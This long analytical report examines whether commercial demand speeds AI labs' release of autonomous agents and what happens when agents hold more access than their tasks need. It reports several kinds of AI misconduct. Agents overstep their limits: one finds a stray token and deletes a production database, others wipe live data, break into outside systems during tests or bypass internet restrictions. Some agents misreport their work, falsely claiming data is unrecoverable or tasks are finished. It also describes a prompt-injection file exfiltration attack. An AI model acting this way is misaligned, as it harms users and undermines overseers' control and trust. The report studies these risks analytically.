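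Cowork is also the best evidence of a lab releasing an agent before fixing a known problem. Within days of the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. PromptArmor pointed out that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in another Claude product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic had warned users about prompt injection and called the product a research preview, but it could have fixed the weakness before releasing Cowork. It isn't known whether Anthropic hurried because of customers, competitors or its own enthusiasm.

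OpenClaw made the demand for broad permissions much more visible. This free, open-source agent by developer Peter Steinberger runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Users can give it access to their email, files and passwords and leave it running all day. It became very popular in late January 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic launched Cowork, so its popularity can't have caused that launch.

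OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. Altman said that Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents and that OpenAI expected this work to quickly become a core part of its products. OpenAI saw a product that people wanted and changed its plans, which is what we would expect if buyer demand makes labs release agents sooner.

But demand for OpenClaw came largely from enthusiasts who ran it on their own computers. Employers were more wary, and *Wired* reported in February that Meta and other technology companies had restricted its use over security fears. OpenClaw also shows that a lab can't keep autonomous agents off the market by declining to build one. Steinberger needed only access to a good model, which several companies sell. This weakens the argument for any single lab to hold back and gives labs a plausible excuse not to.

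### Automated approval

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions. Team customers got it as a research preview the day it was announced, and Enterprise and API customers were due to follow within days. Individuals on the cheaper Pro plan got it in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). Businesses got the option of fewer prompts before many individuals did.

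The order was different when Anthropic made auto mode the default. Only the Pro, Max and Team plans switched in August, and Anthropic planned to switch Enterprise and the cloud platforms "in the coming month". On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on Pro, Max and Team. It still described the Enterprise switch as upcoming.

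| Release | Who got it first | Who got it later |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, October 2024 | Developers and companies on the API | Users of Anthropic's own apps |
| Operator, January 2025 | Individuals on OpenAI's Pro plan | Other subscribers |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Individuals and small teams | Enterprise |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Individuals on the Max plan | Other plans |
| Auto mode as an option, March 2026 | Team, with Enterprise and the API next | Individuals on the Pro plan, in May |
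| Auto mode as the default in Claude Code, August 2026 | Individuals and small teams | Enterprise, still to come on October 22 |
| Cowork merged with chat, September 2026 | Individuals | Enterprise, on October 23 |

Anthropic made large companies wait longest for fewer prompts by default, which counts against the idea that pressure from large buyers led to the change. It doesn't show that they wanted less autonomy, because an Enterprise administrator could already turn auto mode on for the whole company, as Garner Health did. Large customers wanted to decide for themselves when to change. A lab may also try a product on individuals first because it hopes to sell a more reliable version to companies.

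Anthropic cited customers, including the companies that Vorwerck interviewed and a team at Adobe that uses auto mode to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries. But it relied at least as much on the fact that individual users were already approving almost everything or turning the prompts off.

Anthropic does not appear to have cut safety work short before changing the default. It reports several months of testing, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task in a test environment. The researchers replaced an ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also refused less often as they saw more prompts, from about 17% of the time early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

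Testers may have been unusually careless because they have less to lose than employees working on their own company's code. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product, though it had outside help with other tests. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Auto mode may well be an improvement for users who would otherwise click "yes" to everything, but this is less clear for the minority who read their prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

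The latest change may matter more to ordinary office workers. Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) that Enterprise employees can now ask a question and hand over a whole project in the same conversation. Claude moves to a cloud computer when a task requires code or files, and it keeps working after the employee closes the laptop. Harley Barnes of the data company Quantium says in the announcement that clients kept asking which Claude they should use. They wanted a simpler product, and the one they got also gives an agent to every employee who opens a chat, though administrators can limit access by role.

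### What customers pay

Financial evidence supports the claim much more strongly than individual releases do. The prospectus Anthropic filed publicly in October 2026 to sell its shares on the stock market contains the most detailed customer figures any lab has published. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before. More than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million.

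These customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue for the year, an average of about $2.2 million each, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. More than half of the Fortune 500 are in the group that spends over $100,000, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

Existing customers are also spending far more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even counting those who left. Prices fell during this time, so usage must have grown faster than revenue wherever customers stayed with similar models.

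Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. As Sacra explains, an agent may call the model many times while it reads files, runs tests and checks its results, so a customer's bill can grow without any new employees using the product. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent is active on its managed service, on top of the usual fees. If an employee has to approve every step, Anthropic sells less because the agent spends time waiting.

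None of these figures measures demand for *autonomy*. The prospectus figures in the press combine revenue from agents with revenue from chatbots and from companies that build Claude into their own products. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Valued at $183 Billion Amid ‘Exponential Growth in Demand’* gives an older figure for one agent alone. In August 2025, Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, out of more than $5 billion for the whole company. That was about a tenth of the total three months after Claude Code's full launch, and the share has probably changed since. Even a customer who pays for an agent may have someone check all of its work.

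Delaying a new model would be expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. It also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. More than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic had released nothing new, some of those customers would have kept paying for the older model, but others would have left for a competitor. Switching is easy because many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and companies often use Anthropic and OpenAI side by side.

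Anthropic may have experienced this in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, after growing 144% in the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames the slowdown partly on models that users disliked and on the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Price cuts also contributed, and Anthropic estimates that they cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. A lab that has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars may see even 47% quarterly growth as a punishment.

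### Why competition should favour agents

Long before these products existed, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that customers and labs would both come to prefer agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) responds to a proposal to make AI safer by building only "tool AIs", which give advice and leave a person to act on it. Gwern thought such tools would lose to agents for two reasons.

One reason is that a person who reads each recommendation and carries it out is slow and expensive, and adds less as the system improves. A company that removes the person can act faster and more cheaply than its rivals. A manufacturer saves money in the same way when it stops paying someone to review its invoice agent.

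Gwern's other reason is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, which experiment to run next and when to use another program, so it learns and reasons more efficiently than a tool that only answers questions. If this is right, a lab that only wanted the most intelligent model possible would build agents even if no business wanted to buy them.

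Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion using evolutionary theory. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their features to later versions and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet all three conditions. Suppose one invoice agent asks for approval at every step and another doesn't, and buyers save $30,000 a year with the second. More companies will buy the second agent, its maker will have more money for the next version, and competitors will copy it. Unsupervised agents could become common this way even if no one intended it. Hendrycks fears that the same pressure would favour systems that deceive people and gain power over them.

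Both arguments depend on what the market rewards. If unsupervised agents make costly mistakes and buyers have to pay for those mistakes, selection will favour agents that ask for help at the right moments. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had already restricted their agents because the agents were unreliable. The selection argument is strongest when the harm falls on people other than the buyer, because the cheaper agent then keeps its advantage even when it does more damage. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as inevitable, and proposes limits on what AI systems may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

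Both arguments are reasons to expect agents to replace tools eventually, but they are consistent with a lab taking either two years or ten to make that change.

### Other reasons to hurry

Labs also want agents for themselves. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic's staff are also enthusiastic about using autonomous agents. At a conference in the summer of 2026, two of them said that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

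A lab with this plan would build highly autonomous agents even if it had no customers, but it wouldn't have to sell them. Anthropic could keep its best agents for its own researchers. It doesn't, largely because investors wouldn't cover the cost of the researchers' computers indefinitely without revenue. Buyers therefore help finance the research even when it isn't done for them. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. In the announcement, which the Singaporean investment fund GIC also published, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money would help the company serve "historic demand" and stay at the research frontier.

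Competition between labs explains much of the timing. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a similar tool in April and a cloud version in May. In September 2026, Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra before Anthropic's share sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Amodei had published his essay calling for slower development only ten days earlier. But competition isn't wholly separate from demand, because labs compete in large part for customers. A lab worries about a rival's launch mainly because it could lose customers, recruits and investors.

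Investors add pressure too. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking them "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. The race also brings large bills. According to Sacra, Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion for computing and leases in the twelve months from September 2026, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It owes much of this even if its customers use little, so it needs them to hand over more work, whether or not they have asked to.

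Labs also spend heavily to persuade buyers. Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). As a share of revenue, it rose from about 10% to 19%.

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), the $3.17 billion total includes the fees Anthropic pays to Amazon and Google for selling Claude through their clouds. In 2025, 47% of sales went through these partners, who kept about 16 cents of each dollar. If the proportions were the same in 2026, the fees would come to about $1.2 billion, leaving close to $2 billion for salespeople, advertising and other partnerships over six months. When Anthropic announced the new default in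 August, it also stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing that auto mode requires. Demand is still real when a company has subsidised and advertised the product, but the company can't then claim that it merely gave customers what they wanted.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and the labs have pushed agents harder over the same period. This counts against The Decoder's suggestion that year that OpenAI might be turning to agents because ordinary language models were improving more slowly.

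### The pauses of 2026

Buyer demand is not the only influence on when labs release agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, despite demand from customers, after their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that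 run.

Anthropic had similar trouble. Four of its models got into real companies' systems during hacking exercises because an outside testing environment had internet access by mistake. The Indian Express reports that the exercises lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and that an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blames the misconfigured environment and found no sign that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. It suspended some hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. Separately, it delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

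OpenAI paused work again in September, after one of its agents got around an internet restriction during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press also connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

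The clearest case of a lab giving up a sale came days later. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised. Demand did not appear to be the problem, since Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year the next day, up from the more than $40 billion reported in August.

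These decisions show that labs don't release everything they can sell. They are weaker evidence that labs resist commercial pressure in ordinary circumstances. Most of the pauses lasted weeks and affected training or testing, while the labs kept selling their existing agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also acted after incidents that had embarrassed them and attracted regulators' attention. Those incidents happened in the labs' own tests and training, so the permissions that buyers grant can't explain them.

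Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been good business. Companies don't want an agent that ignores its limits, and one disaster at a large customer could cost OpenAI more than a delay. Anthropic makes a more general version of this argument in its prospectus, predicting that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy systems. But it also warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. The warning shows that Anthropic recognises the temptation to cut safety measures to keep up. It doesn't prove that the company has ever done so, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. thezvi reads the same document as a sign that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, apart from letting in outside evaluators.

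### How much of the claim survives

Buyers as a group almost certainly lead labs to release agents sooner. Business customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue and can easily switch to a competitor, and their payments help finance the next models. Without them, Anthropic and its competitors would have less money to build agents and less to lose by waiting. The pressure comes from thousands of customers together, and it would remain if any one of them left.

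There is much less evidence that large companies pushed labs to remove human oversight. The first users to give agents more autonomy were mainly developers, who bypassed permission prompts or tried OpenClaw at home. Labs usually released autonomous features to individuals and small teams first. Large companies mostly asked for time and control, and the labs gave them both. But their spending rewards whichever lab has the most capable model, and the most capable models are now sold as agents, so large companies help pay for autonomy that many of them haven't requested.

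The idea that labs cut safety work short to satisfy buyers has the least support. Anthropic released Cowork with a weakness it knew about, and OpenAI sold a browsing agent while its main security problem remained unsolved, but no one has shown that a business customer was the reason for the hurry in either case. There are also counterexamples. Auto mode was tested for months before it became the default, and OpenAI decided not to sell a model it had finished.

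## What happens when an agent has more access than its task needs?

Usually nothing happens, because an agent that finishes its task without trouble never uses the extra access. The extra access becomes dangerous when the agent gets stuck. In three well-known accidents in 2025 and 2026, an agent doing software work reportedly ran into a problem and responded by deleting something important, which it could do only because it had more access than the work required. In two of them, the buyer and a supplier could each have prevented the damage, so it is hard to say who was at fault. In the third, one company was both buyer and supplier, and people disagree about whether its settings or its agent caused the accident.

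### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them.

The company's founder describes what followed in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent's login details didn't match what the system expected, so it looked for another credential without asking for help. It found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also gave full control of the company's account at Railway, the cloud provider that stored its data. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which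 in nine seconds deleted the storage volume that held the live production database. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every booking and account created since. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers no longer had a PocketOS account but were still paying for one.

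Railway recovered the data that weekend. It keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. By then, the rental firms had lost at least a day to the emergency.

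Five companies or groups of companies were involved, and four of them could have stopped the accident at some point.

| What happened | Who could have stopped it, and how |
|---|---|
| The agent searched outside its task for a credential | PocketOS, by letting it read only the project's own files. Cursor, by asking a person before the agent used a credential it had found |
| It found a working token | PocketOS, by keeping production keys off that computer |
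| The token could delete data as well as manage web addresses | Railway, by making the limits of each token clear. PocketOS, by checking what the token could do |
| The agent deleted a volume without checking what was on it | Anthropic, with a model that checks first. Cursor, by blocking destructive commands |
| Railway carried out the deletion at once | Railway, with a delay or a second confirmation |
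| The visible backups disappeared too | Railway, by protecting them from the same command. PocketOS, by keeping a recent copy with another provider |
| Rental firms opened without their bookings | Railway, by finding the disaster backup sooner. PocketOS, by sending each firm a daily copy of its bookings |

The rental firms were the fifth group. They could have kept their own copies of their bookings, but Crane says they had no idea that a failure like this was possible.

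### How much of the story is the founder's

Crane published his post about 30 hours after the deletion, while his customers were still in trouble and before he knew that Railway could recover the data. The post isn't fully consistent. He quotes Cooper's reply that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. He also believed that his recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the accident, that the deletion had made them look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

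Railway confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, which nobody had asked it to do. Crane is the main source for what the agent was doing before that. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted after the recovery that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented.

The agent's "confession" made the story famous, but it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked for a reason, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the conversation, and it may not match whatever produced the command. The reply is better evidence that the agent had written rules against destructive actions, because Crane recognised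 them from his own project's rules and Cursor's published instructions. The rules didn't stop the agent, and Crane concludes that the limits have to be in the token and the API.

Crane also doesn't say whether his agent was set to ask for approval before it ran commands, though he criticises Cursor for advertising human approval of risky operations. The setting affects the buyer's share of the blame. If someone at PocketOS had turned the prompts off, the company removed a safeguard it had paid for. If the prompts were on and Cursor ran the command anyway, the fault is mostly Cursor's. Crane does have some evidence that Cursor's safeguards had failed before. He writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything.

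### Could PocketOS have used a narrower token?

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that each was "effectively root", meaning it could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers four kinds of access. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment such as staging. The fourth kind is a login for outside apps, for which the user approves specific permissions. The PocketOS token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

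The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Railway limits tokens by project or environment, while Crane wanted to limit them by operation, so that a token for managing web addresses could do nothing else. A token for the staging environment alone would have protected the production database. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage the web addresses of its live service, and a token for the live project might still have been able to delete the live volume. PocketOS could have reduced the danger with the tokens Railway offered, but perhaps not removed it.

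Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. PocketOS didn't give the agent the token, but left it in a file the agent could read, which had the same effect. An agent's real permissions therefore include every working credential it can read on the machine where it runs, even those nobody meant it to use. A buyer who reviews only the tools it has connected to the agent will miss those credentials.

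Crane accepts part of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he wrote, in a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reproduces. But he compared himself to a driver who has paid for airbags and discovers in a crash that the car has none. The comparison fits Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive commands, better than it fits Railway, whose documentation disclosed the danger of immediate deletion and was available for PocketOS to read. Earlier in April, another customer had deleted the wrong volume and asked for help on Railway's forum, in the thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee quoted the documentation and answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway therefore also knew how dangerous the command was, while its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the same action.

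Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo to the API, where most agents work. With that in place, the PocketOS accident would have been a short interruption. The undo doesn't help when an agent deletes records *inside* a database and leaves the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later thread on the same forum, a customer who had wiped data this way asked for the rescue that PocketOS got. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover the storage and not the commands a customer runs in its own database. An invoice agent that can alter or delete ledger entries could do damage that the undo wouldn't reverse.

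### Replit: the supplier accepts the blame

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to make an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, nine days into the work the agent got empty results from the database and ran commands that deleted the live data, including records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, during which nothing may change, and had repeated the instruction to the agent eleven times in capital letters.

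The agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database for both testing and the finished app. SaaStr admits it assumed the two were separate. But Replit gave it no setting to separate them, and SaaStr says Replit's design made a real code freeze impossible. SaaStr could have protected itself only by keeping real records out of the app or by using a different product.

In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He didn't blame his customer, Lemkin, and NDTV reports that he promised him a refund and an investigation. Replit also began to give every app separate test and live databases, with the agent confined to the test one by default. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that existing customers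 would get the change automatically.

The two companies mostly agreed about the cause, and the harshest criticism of the buyer came from outside them. After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and faulted Lemkin for believing the agent when Replit offered a way to restore a project. Lemkin did get the data back, but accounts differ on how. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while his own post from July 18 says that Replit's rollback worked after all.

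SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion, but it attributes the agent's false statement about recovery to a lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. The Stack's criticism is fair, because a customer should check such a claim before despairing, but it concerns only the recovery. Lemkin's trust in the agent's answer didn't cause the deletion, and Replit sold the product to people who aren't programmers and may not know that a rollback exists.

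### Kiro: the same company on every side

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The *Financial Times* reported this in February 2026, citing unnamed Amazon employees. According to their account, as summarised in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it hit a problem, chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and caused a 13-hour outage. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes. This time it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

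Amazon published an unusually sharp reply. It blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It described the outage as very limited, saying that it affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also rejected the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage as "entirely false", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

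Both versions can be true. The misconfigured role made it possible for Kiro to delete the environment, which had to be rebuilt because Kiro chose to delete it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But calling the accident a user error doesn't settle whether an experienced engineer would have tried to solve the problem by deleting a live environment.

Neither account is easy to check. The employees are anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it would rather blame its staff's settings than its product. Amazon responded similarly in March, after reports about outages in its online store. In this second statement, it said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*,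 mocks the two rebuttals as a sign that the company has moved from informing the public to "coping". But Amazon points out that the newspaper corrected some of its claims about the store.

Amazon made Kiro, put it to work and ran the cloud it damaged, so the usual argument between buyer and supplier doesn't arise here. Amazon had more control than either PocketOS or SaaStr, and its rule requiring two approvals would probably have prevented the outage if the engineer's permissions hadn't let Kiro bypass it. SaaStr had the least control, because Replit alone decided what the agent could reach. PocketOS was in between, because it could have stored the token elsewhere but couldn't change the deletion command.

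These accidents differ from the ones in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during the labs' own tests and training. At PocketOS, the agent had a valid token, and Railway's servers did what the token allowed. In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into a company that had given them no access at all. A buyer can prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS by limiting credentials, but only the lab can secure its own test environment. The two kinds are similar in one way, because the PocketOS agent also went looking for a credential that nobody had given it.

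### What happens when researchers try to cause trouble

News reports of accidents leave out most of what investigators would want to know, such as the agent's full settings. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues set up the agents themselves and recorded the results. Each agent had persistent memory, an email account, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and could run shell commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

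The paper describes eleven cases in which things went wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't, much as the Replit agent made a false statement about the rollback.

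One case closely resembles the accidents at PocketOS and AWS. Someone other than an agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its whole local email setup, which its owner used. This didn't protect the secret, because the message was still on the mail provider's server. The agent could have replied that it was unable to delete the message.

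This is good evidence that agents with broad access can fail in these ways even when experts set them up, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers were looking for failures and selected cases to illustrate them. They also didn't run a comparison group with narrower permissions, so the study can't show how much of the damage came from the access and how much from the models' poor judgement. A company could test this by giving the same agent the same hundred tasks twice, once with an employee's full login and once with only the permissions each task needs, then comparing the damage and the number of unfinished tasks.

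### Surveys of incidents

Surveys seem to provide the missing numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 53% of organisations had seen AI agents exceed their permissions. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, found that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had suffered an incident, compared with 17% of those that kept to least privilege. In the Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) survey for Cequence, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only about a third used least-privilege access.

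The 53% figure depends on what respondents meant by "exceed". An agent can't exceed properly enforced permissions except by breaking in. The PocketOS agent stayed within what its token allowed but went far beyond what Crane wanted, which means its permissions were too wide. Many respondents probably had cases like this in mind, but some may have counted an agent that tried to open a forbidden folder and failed, which means the permissions worked.

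Surveys also miss incidents that respondents don't know about. A company with good logs will notice an agent reading the wrong files, but one without logs may truthfully answer that it has seen nothing. A survey can therefore make careful companies look worse than careless ones. It may also count a trivial mistake and a lost database as one incident each.

Teleport's comparison is the most striking, but its more than fourfold difference in incident rates may partly reflect how companies find out that their access is too wide, rather than harm caused by the access. Suppose 200 companies give their agents the same excessive access, and 100 of them have an incident for reasons unrelated to access. Investigators discover the excess at 80 of those 100, while only 30 of the 100 companies without an incident look closely enough to notice it. In a survey, 110 companies would then call their systems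 over-privileged, and 80 of them (73%) would have had an incident, compared with 20 of the other 90 (22%). That gap is nearly as large as Teleport's, even though access had no effect on the number of incidents.

Companies that use least privilege also tend to be careful in other ways. They may test agents longer, train their staff better or run fewer agents, and any of these could lower their incident rate. Permissions very likely have some effect, since an agent without a working token could not have deleted PocketOS's database. But Teleport's figures don't show how much a typical company would gain by narrowing its agents' access and changing nothing else.

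At least six in ten of EMA's respondents were confident without using least privilege, so the result is better evidence about managers than about accidents. Some of them may have had other protections, such as an isolated test environment. Others may have been wrongly confident, like Crane, who told ABC News after the deletion, "I thought we were protected."

Teleport and Cequence both profit when companies worry about access, and many of the Cloud Security Alliance's corporate members sell security products. A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing results, through the questions it asks and the findings it puts in the headline. Security companies also supplied much of the expert comment on PocketOS. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the head of Keeper Security calls the accident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". He acknowledges that the agent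 guessed and acted without verification, but he treats the accident as a problem of access rather than of the model. That is a reasonable view of the token's role, but a model that checked what was on the volume might not have deleted it.

### Why nobody can count the accidents

Unlike surveys, public lists of incidents give names and dates for each case, but they include only what becomes public. The AI Incident Database's entry on the PocketOS accident, *Incident 1469*, is based on three news articles that go back to Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views within a week. An accident at a company that restored its data and told no one would be missing from the database, and the Kiro outage might have stayed unknown if employees hadn't talked to a newspaper.

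The database calls its descriptions alleged. It lists Cursor, its parent company Anysphere, and Anthropic as developers of the system, and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. It also lists PocketOS as a harmed party, along with the rental firms. Railway could have prevented the damage with a two-day delay, but the database assigns the company no role and lists only its API and storage among the systems involved. Anyone who used such records to count how often buyers or labs were at fault would miss the infrastructure provider.

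New cases keep appearing. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. But such reports can't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because the number of people using them has grown so quickly. That would require knowing how many tasks agents completed with the same access without deleting anything, and no public database records those.

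## When is an agent's autonomy unnecessary?

An agent's autonomy is unnecessary if restricting it would cost less than the expected harm the restriction prevents, including harm to third parties. Expected harm is the cost of an accident multiplied by how often it is likely to happen, so a $200,000 accident every two years counts as $100,000 a year. Courts often make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent. The answer can differ from one restriction to another, so a company may be right to stop reviewing an agent's steps but wrong to let it keep an administrator's login.

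### Three ways to run the same agent

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year for a company. A person could review its steps for $3 per task, so the company saves $30,000 a year by skipping the review. The agent makes one destructive error every two years on average. Each error costs $200,000, because the agent's login lets it delete almost anything. The company could also give the agent a login that covers only what its tasks require. This would cost $4,000 a year, including staff time for tasks the agent can no longer finish alone, and would reduce the damage from each error to $5,000.

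| Arrangement | Saved by skipping review | Cost of narrow credentials | Expected damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, no review | $30,000 | none | $100,000 | −$70,000 |
| Full access, every step reviewed | none | none | $86,400 | −$86,400 |
| Narrow credentials, no review | $30,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 | +$23,500 |

The reviewer in the second row catches 13.6% of the destructive errors, which is the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, the company pays $30,000 to prevent $13,600 of damage. The reviewer would have to catch 30% of the errors for the company to break even.

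Narrow credentials prevent $97,500 of damage for $4,000, so the agent's wide access is clearly unnecessary. Its freedom from review is harder to call unnecessary, because once the credentials are narrow, even a perfect reviewer could prevent only another $2,500 of damage a year. A company that considered review first might conclude otherwise, because a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would look like a good investment while the agent still had full access. It therefore makes sense to consider the cheapest restriction first and then work out how much more damage the others would prevent.

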